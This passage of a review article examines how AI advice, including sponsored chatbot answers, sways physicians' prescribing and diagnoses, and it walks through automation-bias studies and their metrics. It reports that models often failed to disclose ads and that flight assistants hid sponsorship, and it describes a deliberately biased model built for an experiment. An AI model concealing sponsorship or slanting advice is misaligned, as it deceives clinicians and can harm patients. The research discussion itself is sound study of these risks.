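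Even with a separation policy, the company has a commercial interest in pleasing its advertisers. That interest could affect which journals it licenses, which sources it ranks first or which new features it builds, even if advertisers have no direct say in its answers. Outsiders can't easily check, because they don't see the system prompt or the ranking. That is a reason to want audits, though it isn't evidence that OpenEvidence has biased its answers.

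The argument for advertising is that it pays for access. Physicians in small practices may not have an employer who buys an expensive reference service, and many of the questions clinicians ask OpenEvidence are outside their own field. If they would otherwise use a general chatbot or not search at all, a free specialist tool could improve their decisions even if its ads shift some prescriptions toward more expensive drugs. Qiu and Mei also accept that people short of time can benefit when a system shows them a relevant product.

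The strength of this argument depends on how accurate the tool is and how much the ads influence physicians, neither of which the JAMA study measured. Access also doesn't have to depend on drug advertising. Hospitals, insurers or governments could pay for the same tool, though someone would have to persuade them to.

### What an advertising policy would have to cover

Ads and answers have to stay separate throughout a conversation. A chatbot normally receives the earlier exchanges again each time the user asks a follow-up question. If the software included the ads shown with those exchanges, the model would write later answers under much the same conditions as in the Omar experiment. A careful policy would therefore require the software to keep ad text out of the model's input and choose each ad only after the answer is complete.

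The interface needs to label ads, because developers can't count on the model to disclose them. Models didn't mention the ad in about 70% of the free-text answers in the Omar study, and the flight assistants often hid sponsorship. Even when an ad is labeled, a physician can't tell from the label whether the sponsor's material has changed the answer above it.

Omar and colleagues recommend testing systems with and without promotional content. Detecting a small influence takes many answers. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, a tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 35% to 47.6% needs about 240 independent answers in each condition. For a rise from 35% to 38%, similar to the smallest effect among OpenAI's models, the tester needs about 4,000 in each. The average shift across drugs can also be small even when the shift for one drug is large, so a regulator would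 want results for each drug as well as for the whole tool.

Practice Fusion's agreement with prosecutors required an independent organization to approve any sponsored alert before release, and it made the company publish documents about its unlawful conduct. Prior approval suits a fixed rule because a reviewer can read the trigger and the full text of the alert. A reviewer can't read every answer an LLM might give, but could still inspect the system prompt, the list of sources and the results of paired tests, and could repeat the tests whenever the developer changed the model.

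### From a sponsored answer to a prescription

No study appears to have measured whether commercial influence on AI advice changes what physicians prescribe. Omar and colleagues did not examine prescriptions, costs or patient outcomes, and the flight and book experiments could not have examined them.

*Directional AI Advice* (2026) comes closest, because it looked for the effects of AI advice in the records of medical visits. The models tended to advise caution about medication and more diagnostic testing, though their advice on medication varied widely between developers. Visits in the group exposed to the advice involved significantly more testing than those in either comparison group. These tendencies came from the models, not a sponsor, so the study did not test the effect of advertising. It suggests, however, that a consistent tendency in AI advice can affect care in the clinic.

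A direct test would randomly assign physicians to the same tool with or without drug ads, then compare how often they prescribed the advertised drugs. The effect on prescriptions would probably be smaller than the effect on the tool's answers, because physicians don't follow every answer. If they followed the model's choice of drug one time in five, a 12.7 percentage point rise in how often it recommended advertised drugs would add about 2.5 prescriptions for those drugs per 100 patients. The one-in-five rate is hypothetical, and nobody has measured the real rate for sponsored advice.

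## How advice shifts a decision without the physician noticing

A physician who prescribes what a tool suggests may know that the suggestion changed the decision. To show that the influence went unnoticed, researchers need to measure how far the advice moved the decision and ask the physician whether it had any effect. If the measurement shows an effect and the physician reports none, the physician either didn't notice the influence or didn't report it.

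To show that advice shifted a decision unnoticed, a study needs evidence both that the decision changed and that the physician did not recognize the influence. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), physicians treating simulated patients changed a fluid or drug dose in 105 of 228 trials after seeing an AI's suggestion, but they may have weighed each suggestion and agreed with it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of AI advice outside medicine, therefore treats changed decisions and recognized influence as separate outcomes.

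AI advice can change individual decisions without changing their average, for example if one physician raises a dose and another lowers it. In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology* (2025), nine evaluators chose radiation doses for eight lung cancer patients, and eight did so for nine liver cancer patients. Most statistical tests on the grouped decisions found no effect of the AI, yet the evaluators changed 75 of the 144 individual decisions. Some of these changes may have come from simply looking at the patient a second time.

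Counting accepted recommendations can also miss influence. Sivaraman and colleagues found physicians making choices one step away from poor advice, which such a count would treat as independent. The researchers could compare these choices with unaided decisions because they hid the advice for one randomly chosen case per physician.

### What doctors thought of the tool and what it did to their doses

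Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, measured how far advice moved drug doses. They recruited 86 intensive care doctors and gave each of them 16 sepsis cases on a computer, the first four as practice. For every patient, the doctor chose a dose of intravenous fluid and a dose of vasopressor for the next hour. The cases came from a pool of 24, and each doctor worked under all four conditions, or arms, with different patients:

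- **Baseline:** the patient's data alone.
- **Peers:** the data plus a chart of the doses other doctors had given to similar patients.
- **AI:** the data plus the doses recommended by the AI Clinician, the sepsis system trained on past intensive care records.
- **Explained AI:** the same recommendation plus the five patient measurements that contributed most to it.

The researchers then compared the doses that different doctors chose for the same patient.

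| Information added | Shift in fluid (mL per hour) | p-value | Shift in vasopressor (µg/kg per minute) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peers | 70 | 0.872 | 0.04 | 0.201 |
| AI | 90 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| Explained AI | 85 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

Both AI arms differed significantly from baseline (p < 0.05), and the peer arm did not. But the measured shifts overstate the influence of the advice. They ignore direction, so 50 mL more and 50 mL less both count as 50, and two groups of doctors with identical information would also differ somewhat by chance. The fluid shift was only 20 mL per hour larger with the AI's advice than with the peer chart, and the researchers tested each arm against baseline but did not test AI against peers.

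The doctors spent about as long on each case with the AI's dose (79 seconds) as without it (83 seconds), so there is no sign that they deliberated longer over the advice. Advice to give more than the baseline dose made doctors' choices more varied, and advice to give less made them more alike.

Afterward, the doctors rated the explanations about 2 out of 5 for usefulness. These ratings did not predict how closely a doctor had followed the explained advice. A doctor's general attitude to AI did not significantly predict it either, and experience made almost no difference.

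This doesn't prove that the influence went unnoticed. The researchers asked doctors whether the explanations were useful, not whether the advice had changed the dose they chose. Adding explanations also had no measurable effect beyond that of showing the AI's dose alone, so a doctor who called them useless could have been right and still have moved toward that dose. The result does show that a hospital can't learn how a tool affects prescriptions by asking doctors what they think of its explanations.

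### Asking physicians whether the AI changed their decision

In *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment*, Ryan, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 420 US primary care physicians a vignette about a patient with symptoms of depression or of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Each physician first judged whether the patient was a good candidate for an antidepressant or a referral. An AI tool then gave randomly assigned advice to treat or not to treat, and the physician made a final decision. The researchers also asked whether the physician would have decided differently without the tool.

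| First assessment | Tool's advice | Changed their decision | Said they would have decided differently without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against treating | Treat | 67% | 27% |
| Against treating | Don't treat | 18% | 6% |
| In favor of treating | Don't treat | 22% | 27% |
| In favor of treating | Treat | 5% | 7% |

Of the physicians who first opposed treatment and then received advice to treat, 67% changed their decision, but only 27% said the tool had made the difference. At least 40% of the group therefore changed their decision without crediting the tool.

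Some physicians may have changed their decisions for other reasons. When both they and the tool had opposed treatment, 18% still switched to treating, perhaps because judging a candidate and making a decision are slightly different questions. Since the advice was random, comparing the two kinds of advice removes changes that would have happened anyway. Among physicians who first opposed treatment, advice to treat raised the share who changed by 49 percentage points and the share who credited the tool by 21. Among those who first favored treatment, advice not to treat raised the share who changed by 17 points and the share who credited the tool by 20. Physicians therefore reported about the same influence in both directions, although the measured influence was nearly three times as large toward treatment.

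The largest gap comes from a small group of physicians. The published percentages and confidence intervals imply that about 63 of the 420 physicians first opposed treatment and about 30 of these received advice to treat. Of those 30, about 20 changed their decision and 8 credited the tool. Physicians' answers about the tool's influence are also noisy, since more physicians said the tool had dissuaded them from treatment than had changed their decision.

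Ryan and colleagues suggest that the physicians were either less aware of the AI's influence or less willing to admit it. A physician who worries about legal liability may want the final decision to look like an independent judgment. The survey can't separate the two explanations, so it shows that the AI influenced physicians in ways they didn't report, but not how much of that influence they failed to notice.

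Other physicians acknowledge being influenced. *Influence of artificial intelligence on ophthalmologists' judgments in glaucoma* (2025) gave ophthalmologists advice from a simulated AI and asked them to rate its effect on their judgment. More than half of the trainees and more than half of the experts chose "mild". Trainees tended to rate the effect higher, though not significantly so, and the AI did influence less experienced ophthalmologists more. Across the groups, then, the ratings roughly matched behavior. But "mild" doesn't correspond to a specific number of changed diagnoses, so the ratings can't show whether individual ophthalmologists judged the effect correctly.

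Interviews are weaker evidence because they don't measure behavior. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* (2026), most of the German general practice trainees said that responsibility for decisions remained with the physician. One said they would "never simply adopt" an AI's answer. Three described a case in which they had been at risk of being strongly influenced, which at least shows that some physicians notice the influence.

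### Advice in one direction can count for more

Advice to treat influenced the primary care physicians more than advice not to. Ryan and colleagues again point to liability, since a physician may feel more exposed after declining a treatment that a tool explicitly recommended than after giving one it advised against. The fairly low risk of the next steps in the vignettes may also have contributed.

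Another possible explanation is that the physicians who initially opposed treatment were less sure of themselves. About 85% thought at the outset that the patient was a good candidate, so advice to treat moved the rest toward the view that most of their colleagues already held. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need a case that most physicians would leave untreated.

In a British experiment, an AI tool's advice influenced clinicians toward leaving treatment as it was. Bolton, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of artificial intelligence-driven decision support on uncertain antimicrobial prescribing*, asked 42 clinicians from 23 hospitals whether the patients in 12 vignettes could switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics. An early switch can spare the patient unnecessary intravenous treatment, but hospitals often delay it. The clinicians saw the usual information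 for every case and the tool's advice for only some.

In most vignettes, clinicians made similar decisions with and without the tool, and they could often recognize and ignore wrong advice. Where the researchers did find a statistical difference, the tool moved clinicians toward not switching, with an odds ratio of 0.13 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.50). If 70% of a group would choose to switch without the tool, an effect of that size would reduce the share to 23%.

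According to the trade-press summary *AI support shifts antibiotic switching decisions*, decisions changed most clearly in one vignette where the AI and a second, guideline-based tool both advised against switching. Most clinicians without the tools switched the patient, while most with them did not. Because the clinicians had both tools, the change can't be attributed to the AI alone.

The same summary reports that half of the participants disagreed that the AI had changed their decisions, and suggests that clinicians may not recognize subtle shifts. But many of the participants who disagreed may have been right. If the tool made a clear difference in one case out of 12, a clinician could easily have made all the same decisions without it. The experiment compared groups and did not record each clinician's decision before the advice appeared, so it can't show which clinicians the tool influenced.

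CAMO-Net's *How AI decision support influences antibiotic prescribing* (2025), the research team's own account, links the shift to the caution that clinicians described in interviews. Caution could also reconcile the two experiments, since starting a low-risk treatment and continuing intravenous antibiotics can both feel like the safer choice. Advice may influence physicians most when it supports the option that feels safer. This is only a hypothesis, because neither experiment varied how safe an option felt.

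In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, emergency physicians looking for collapsed lungs on chest radiographs ordered more simulated CT scans after AI alerts, mainly for patients who did have a collapsed lung. Every AI result in the study was correct, so the physicians may have been responding to good information rather than to a preference for caution.

### Instructions and flags

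The wording of advice can also change its influence, even when the underlying prediction stays the same. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested this with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Participants read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in a mental health emergency. They chose whether to send medical help or call the police, and were to call the police only if they thought he might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether each summary described the man as African-American or Caucasian and whether it identified him as Muslim.

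One group received no AI advice. The others received advice from either an unbiased language model or one that the researchers had trained to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. Training on 2,000 short example sentences was enough to create that bias. Some participants saw the advice as an instruction, such as to call the police, while others saw a flag for a risk of violence.

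The table gives the results for clinicians as odds ratios, where 1 means no difference.

| Advice | Calling the police: African-American vs. Caucasian | Calling the police: Muslim vs. religion not mentioned | Effect of the model suggesting police |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | – |
| Instruction, unbiased model | 0.72 | 0.98 | 2.74 |
| Instruction, biased model | 1.54 | 1.49 | 2.82 |
| Flag, unbiased model | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.57 |
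| Flag, biased model | 1.12 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

The clinicians showed no significant bias on their own. Biased instructions made them significantly more likely to call the police for African-American and Muslim men, but biased flags did not. A clinician could hardly have noticed this effect, because each one saw a given call with only one version of the man's identity. The disparity appears only when someone compares many decisions.

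The evidence that flags prevent bias is weaker than that contrast suggests. By a rough calculation from the published confidence intervals, biased instructions and biased flags differed clearly in how often clinicians followed the model and fairly clearly in the disparity by religion, but the difference in the disparity by race could be due to chance. Flags may also weaken good advice, since the unbiased model's effect was smaller with flags (1.57) than with instructions (2.74).

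It is also unclear why clinicians followed the unbiased flags but not the biased ones. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model recommended the police so often that clinicians stopped finding its advice reasonable. If so, clinicians might follow a model with a subtler bias.

A flag reflects someone's priorities even when it recommends nothing. *Owning Decisions* argues that systems that only describe a situation don't give value-neutral information. In the hotline experiment, the software flagged the risk that the caller would be violent. It could instead have flagged the risk that the police would hurt him, which would have steered clinicians away from calling them.

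### Silence and missing findings

When the hotline model detected no risk of violence, participants in the flag groups saw no flag. The missing flag corresponded to a recommendation for medical help, but nothing on the screen indicated this.

The most direct evidence on silent alerts is still the simulated prescribing experiment, in which participants missed more errors when the software gave no alert than when they had no software. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) examined a tool that withholds its prediction when it is too uncertain. Withholding predictions reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, in which clinicians missed a disease. Clinicians may have taken the lack of a prediction as reassurance, or they may just have lost some correct warnings in difficult cases.

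There is even less evidence on summaries that leave out a finding. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* compared primary care notes written with and without AI scribes. Notes written with a scribe recorded more psychiatric symptoms but were less likely to document any management of them. Psychiatric News' *AI Scribes Note More Psychiatric Symptoms, Lead to Less Diagnosis, Treatment* reports a sample of 20,302 adults.

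That headline is stronger than the study can support. The study was retrospective, and clinicians who use scribes may differ from those who don't. A scribe may record symptoms that a patient mentioned in passing and the physician judged too mild to treat. The researchers also measured management from the notes, so if a scribe omitted a treatment, it would look as if the physician had not given one.

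Researchers could test the effect of omissions directly by giving physicians the same case with either a complete summary or one that leaves out an important finding, then counting the missed diagnoses with each. Asking the physicians about the effect would reveal little, because they cannot say how a finding they never saw would have changed their decision.

### When the influence helps

Influence can also correct a physician's mistake. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, showed 50 US physicians a video of an actor playing a patient with possible heart trouble. Half saw a White man and half saw a Black woman, both following the same script. The patient had felt tired and short of breath after a walk, felt better after resting and thought it was probably nothing.

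The physicians answered four questions about risk and treatment and could revise each answer after seeing advice from GPT-4. The researchers had prepared the advice for two of the questions, and the physicians could ask the model whatever they liked for the other two. Average accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who saw the male patient and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the female patient. The gain was about the same in both groups, so the advice did not widen the difference between them.

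Much of the improvement came from one question. At first, only 12% of the physicians chose the correct answer, full-dose aspirin and referral to an emergency department. Another 62% chose low-dose aspirin and a stress test within two or three days, and 26% would have sent the patient home for a week.

These physicians knew that the researchers were studying the AI's influence on them, and they revised their answers openly. The result shows that physicians will accept good advice, but not how much of the gain came from that advice, because no group of physicians reconsidered their answers without seeing GPT-4's.

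GPT-4 also had an advantage because it received a sentence naming the abnormality on the electrocardiogram, while the physicians had to read the image, and some seem to have missed the abnormality. Goh and colleagues reply that the patient's score on a standard heart risk scale would have stayed in the "moderate" category without the abnormality. But if GPT-4's answer mentioned it, the answer could still have alerted physicians who had overlooked it.

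The benefit also depended on the version of the model. When the researchers repeated the prompts in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes recommended doing the stress test within two or three days. That answer would have confirmed physicians' most common mistake.

### Putting a number on influence

Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026), in *Under what influence*, propose measures that separate influence from agreement. They define influence as a system's capacity to change a user's mind through its output, or to change how the user sees a decision, including how confident they are in it. Unlike persuasion, influence requires no intention. Under this definition, a tool can influence a physician without changing the physician's decision, for example by making the physician too confident to look for another diagnosis.

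Their *influence index* compares the clinician's agreement with the AI before and after seeing its advice:

Influence index = A(final decision, AI) − A(first decision, AI)

The quantity A measures agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Suppose a physician and an AI would agree on half of 100 X-rays by chance. If the physician's first answers match the AI's on 60 of them, A is roughly (60 − 50)/(100 − 50), or 0.2. If the final answers match on 75, A rises to 0.5, and the influence index is the difference, 0.3. The index counts movement toward right and wrong advice equally.

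Campagner and colleagues applied their measures to four earlier experiments in which clinicians recorded a decision before seeing the AI's. The researchers report a total of 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, although the four samples they describe add up to 314 clinicians.

| Task | Clinicians | Final decisions that matched the AI | Decisions changed after advice | Influence index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
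| Knee MRI | 12 | 71% | 6% | 0.00 |
| Spine X-ray | 7 | 72% | 24% | 0.27 |
| Electrocardiogram | 21 | 79% | 10% | 0.18 |
| Endoscopy | 274 | 81% | 8% | 0.13 |

The MRI and X-ray readers agreed with the AI about equally often, but only the X-ray readers' answers had shifted toward the AI's. The radiologists reading MRI scans were right 79% of the time unaided and the AI was right 80%, so they often agreed because both were right. An audit that counted only agreement would have wrongly suggested that the AI influenced both groups equally. The X-ray figure is uncertain because it comes from seven orthopedists reading 12 images each.

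The researchers also wanted to know whether influence was appropriate. They start with the share of decisions in which the clinician responded well to the advice:

Appropriate reliance = (n₀₁₁ + n₁₀₁ + n₀₀₁ + n₁₁₁↑ + n₀₀₀↓)/N

The three digits stand for the clinician's first decision, the AI's advice and the final decision, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. For instance, n₀₁₁ counts cases in which right advice corrected a wrong decision. If all three were right, the case counts only if the clinician became more confident (↑), and if all three were wrong, only if the clinician became less confident (↓). N is the total number of cases. *Appropriate influence* then compares this share with E, the share expected if the clinician's and the AI's decisions were unrelated:

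Appropriate influence = 1 − (1 − appropriate reliance)/(1 − E)

A score of 1 is perfect and a score of 0 is no better than chance. The X-ray readers scored −0.22, even though their odds of a correct decision doubled with the AI's help. This may be because a clinician who is right, sees the AI agree and stays just as confident counts as a failure, even if they had already chosen the top of the confidence scale. The influence index is easier to interpret.

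Neither measure records whether clinicians knew that the AI had influenced them. An index of 0.27 among seven orthopedists could mean that they deliberately accepted good advice or that it swayed them without their noticing. Researchers could find out by asking clinicians after each case whether the advice had made a difference, then comparing their answers with the two recorded decisions. This would be harder in a hospital, where a sepsis banner may appear before the physician has formed a view, so there would be no initial decision to compare with the final one.

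## How automation bias is measured and what the trials found

The influence index rises whenever clinicians move toward the AI's advice, whether or not it is right, while automation bias includes only changes that make a decision worse. To measure automation bias, researchers need to know when the advice was wrong and what the physician would have decided without it, but many experiments record only when the advice was wrong. Published rates of automation bias range from about 7% to well over half, and much of that variation comes from teams using different denominators.

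### RAIR and RSR

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed a pair of rates for experiments in which people decide once alone, see the AI's advice and then decide again. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets them out as counts. *Relative AI reliance* (RAIR) covers the cases where the physician was first wrong and the AI right, and gives the share in which the physician switched to the right answer. *Relative self-reliance* (RSR) covers the cases where the physician was first right and the AI wrong, and gives the share in which the physician kept the right answer. In the same three-digit notation as appropriate reliance (first decision, AI's advice, final decision):

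RAIR = n₀₁₁/(n₀₁₁ + n₀₁₀)

RSR = n₁₀₁/(n₁₀₁ + n₁₀₀)

Someone who accepts all advice has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and someone who ignores it all has the reverse, so neither rate means much without the other. A physician who can tell good advice from bad will accept good advice more often, so her RAIR will be higher than 100% minus her RSR. For example, a physician who corrects 60 of 120 errors and gives up 20 of 80 right answers has a RAIR of 50% and an RSR of 75%, which means she accepts 50% of good advice and 25% of bad.

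Both rates leave out cases in which the physician and the AI agree from the start. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) explains that such cases don't clearly show reliance. But if both are wrong, the AI's agreement may stop the physician from looking further, and neither rate counts that harm. The rates also leave out omission errors that occur because the software gave no advice.

### The pathology experiment

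In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology professionals, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in tissue images, both with and without AI. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few tumor cells.

The participants first estimated the share of tumor cells in 20 images without AI. Two weeks later they repeated the task on the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen, for a total of 560 assisted assessments. The AI was a working model whose estimates were very accurate for about half of the images and substantially wrong for the rest. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, because direct DNA sequencing requires at least 25% tumor cells.

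Participants crossed the 25% threshold in the AI's direction 67 times, switching to a right answer in 29 cases and to a wrong one in 38. The paper reports an automation bias rate of about 7%, based on those 38 cases out of 560 (6.8%).

Most of those 560 assessments could not have produced this error, because the AI was right or the participant was already wrong. Calculating RSR requires the number of assessments in which the participant was initially right and the AI was wrong, which the paper doesn't report. The closest figure is the 234 assessments in which the AI's estimate was further from the truth than the participant's own.

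| Assessments counted | Number | Share wrongly overturned |
|---|---|---|
| All assisted assessments | 560 | 7% |
| AI further from the truth than the participant | 234 | 16% |
| Participant first right and AI wrong, supposing the AI was wrong on 5 of the 20 images | At most 140 | At least 27% |

The 16% is approximate and probably too low, because the 234 cases probably include some in which following the AI would not count as an error. For example, if the true value is 40%, an AI estimate of 60% is worse than a participant's 45%, but both are on the correct side of the threshold. The last row uses a hypothetical number of AI errors to show how high the rate could plausibly be. RSR would then be at most 73%.

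The AI may not have caused all 38 errors. Every participant worked alone first and then with the AI, and nobody repeated the task alone. Visual estimates of tumor cells are imprecise, so a participant who first said 22% might have said 27% two weeks later without any help. A group that judged the images twice without AI would have shown how often estimates change like this.

Whether the AI helped in this experiment depended on how error was measured. The participants' average distance from the true value fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But at the 25% line, which separates samples that are fit for testing from those that are not, switches toward the AI created nine more errors than they corrected. A laboratory that mainly needs to know whether samples are fit for testing might therefore not want the tool, even though it reduced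 average error.

A participant could make this kind of error without adopting the AI's answer. Rosbach and colleagues estimated that final answers gave a weight of 0.55 to the participant's first estimate and 0.44 to the AI's. They interpret the AI's weight as *anchoring*, in which the first answer a person sees influences their later judgment. With these weights, someone who first estimated 18% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would finish at about 28%. That is closer to the participant's own number than to the AI's, but if the first estimate was right, it is on the wrong side of the cutoff.

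Participants gave the AI a weight of 0.74 when its estimate was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. This suggests that they could partly tell good advice from bad, but the difference probably exaggerates how well. The AI was more likely to be closer when a participant's first estimate was unusually poor, and participants would often have improved on such an estimate at a second attempt even without the AI.

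### Ten seconds per image

Participants had a ten-second countdown for half of the images. They wrongly overturned 19 of 280 assessments in each condition, so time pressure had no visible effect on the error rate. With so few errors, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure instead made the errors more severe, because the average distance from the truth in these cases rose from 19.4 to 27.8 percentage points. The evidence for this is weak because the individual errors varied so much that the difference is less than 1.5 times its standard error, even if all 38 errors are treated as independent. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the experiment, adds that reliance in these cases rose from 0.58 to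 0.65, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its answer. That difference is smaller than its standard error.

There is better evidence that time pressure increases reliance in general. Across all assisted assessments, average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant increase. The measure includes reliance on good advice, so the increase isn't necessarily harmful. The researchers note that pathologists usually feel pressure from the number of specimens waiting, not from a time limit on each one.

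Reliance fell with experience. After adjusting for confidence, participants with more than 15 years in the field scored about 0.18 lower than those with fewer than five. Only two participants were in the least experienced group, so that comparison depends heavily on assuming that reliance falls steadily from one experience group to the next.

### Earlier figures and the effect of experience

Researchers usually compare their results with a 2012 systematic review by Kate Goddard and colleagues. Rosbach and colleagues cite it for rates of 6% to 11% in other medical specialties and argue that the similarity to their own 7% shows that automation bias is robust. The similarity is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rate depends on how often the software was wrong. A team that gave physicians twice as many wrong suggestions could get twice the rate from the same behavior.

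Rosbach and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which wrong advice made an incorrect clinical judgment 26% more likely. This increase is relative, so an error rate of 20% would rise to about 25%.

The numbers are much larger when researchers look only at cases with wrong advice. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. The drop was smaller with more experience but still large, from 81% to 25% for moderately experienced radiologists and from 82% to about 45% for very experienced ones.

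Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found a sharper divide among trainees. They gave 20 radiology residents 15 fictional breast cases, written as imaging reports by ChatGPT-4 Turbo and checked by two radiologists. Each report included an AI estimate of cancer risk and a sentence interpreting it. Each resident saw some estimates that matched expert opinion and others that were very wrong. The residents then chose the next step, such as a biopsy or routine annual screening.

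| Residents and cases | Correct next step, right AI estimate | Correct next step, wrong AI estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage, all cases | 77% | 45% |
| Early-stage, malignant cases | 92% | 48% |
| Advanced, all cases | 91% | 89% |
| Advanced, malignant cases | 88% | 96% |

The advanced residents barely changed, although Dratsch's most experienced radiologists lost more than 35 percentage points. This may be because the residents read a written description of the lesion, so those who knew how to interpret it could check the AI's estimate against the text. The radiologists had to find and judge the lesion on the image themselves. The wrong estimates in the resident study were also off by 33 to 80 percentage points, which made them easier to spot.

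The early-stage figures for malignant cases come from only about 25 evaluations with each kind of estimate. The study also had no condition without AI, so the drop from 77% to 45% combines the benefit of right advice with the harm of wrong advice. If these residents would have scored 60% alone, wrong advice lowered their score by 15 points, but if they would have scored 50%, it lowered it by only 5.

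### Physicians trained to check an LLM

Early-stage residents might be misled because they know little about either breast imaging or AI. Qazi and colleagues tested physicians who had taken a course on AI in a 2026 NEJM AI trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of training on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. They could consult diagnostic recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and conventional resources, but didn't have to. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to receive the model's recommendations unaltered. For the other 22, they planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six vignettes.

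Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They scored the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group given unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and the group given recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. For the first-choice diagnosis alone, accuracy was 90.5% in the first group and 76.1% in the second, with an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

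These averages understate the effect of each wrong recommendation, because half of the vignettes contained no error. If the two groups did equally well on those, their scores differed by about 28 points on the three vignettes with errors. The exact difference is uncertain because each group had only 22 physicians.

The trial shows that physicians who have learned to question an LLM and are free to ignore it score lower when it gives them wrong recommendations instead of right ones. It doesn't show whether they would have done better without AI, because no group worked without it. If similar physicians would score 65% alone, the tool raised scores by about 8 points even for those who received planted errors, perhaps through the three good recommendations. If they would score 80%, it lowered those scores by about 7 points. The physicians also gave no answers before seeing the advice, so RSR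 can't be calculated, and a physician whom the AI misled can't be distinguished from one who would have made the mistake anyway.

Every participant had the training, so the trial also does not show that training fails to protect physicians. The training prevented about half of the harm if untrained physicians would have lost 30 points, but none if they would have lost 14.

Planting errors in half of the vignettes could lead to an underestimate or an overestimate of automation bias. It gives physicians several chances to notice that the tool is unreliable and become more careful. In practice, errors from a good model are rarer, so physicians may be less watchful when one appears. But a model's natural errors may also be less convincing than ones that researchers write to mislead.

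*Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) appraises nine main studies of AI-assisted diagnosis, including this trial and a mammography experiment on automation bias. It concludes that the evidence of harm from reliance on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

### Automated advice or any advice

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raise a more basic objection, that wrong information misleads physicians whatever its source. A mistaken laboratory report or a colleague who was confident but wrong would also have lowered the scores in the Qazi trial. To show that physicians were misled because the advice came from a machine, researchers would have to give other physicians the same wrong advice from a person.

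Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, had already run such a comparison. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who also read chest X-rays but have less training in it than radiologists. Each participant received eight X-rays with short case descriptions and diagnostic advice, which was inaccurate in two of the cases. All of the advice came from human experts, but the researchers told half of the participants that it came from an AI and the other half that it came from an experienced radiologist.

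Physicians performed much worse with inaccurate advice, whichever label it carried. Radiologists performed about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians about 38% better. The label had no significant effect on accuracy in either group. Both groups did slightly better when the advice supposedly came from a person (p = 0.18 for radiologists and 0.08 for the others), so a small effect of the AI label remains possible, but a large one is unlikely.

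This supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu. Most of the apparent automation bias in this experiment was a general tendency to accept a diagnosis that somebody had already supplied. Gaube and colleagues suggest that the advice anchored the physicians, who then looked for signs that confirmed it.

However, some indirect evidence suggests that people may give more weight to advice from a machine. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved about 30% of the way from their own estimate toward outside advice. In studies of algorithmic advice, the figure was about 45% for people in general, 54% for general practitioners estimating cancer risk, and 51% for the pathology professionals. But these studies differed in their tasks and in the quality of the advice, so the comparison is much weaker than one in which only the label changes.

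The experiment by Gaube et al. can't show whether AI tools in use mislead physicians more than colleagues do, because it held constant everything else that distinguishes the two. A physician usually asks a colleague for advice after looking at the case, and can ask how sure the colleague is. Software may answer before the physician has looked, and it can repeat the same error at every hospital that uses it, while colleagues at different hospitals make different mistakes. The experiment also tested only wrong advice, not omission errors, which the flight simulator and prescribing experiments found by comparing people with and without an automated aid.

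A physician can give automated advice too much weight without trusting the machine more than a colleague, so the objection affects the explanation for why physicians follow wrong advice more than it affects the danger of their doing so. It does change which remedies look promising. If physicians follow wrong advice from any source, reminding them that an answer came from an AI will probably do little, while having them form an opinion before they see the advice might do more.

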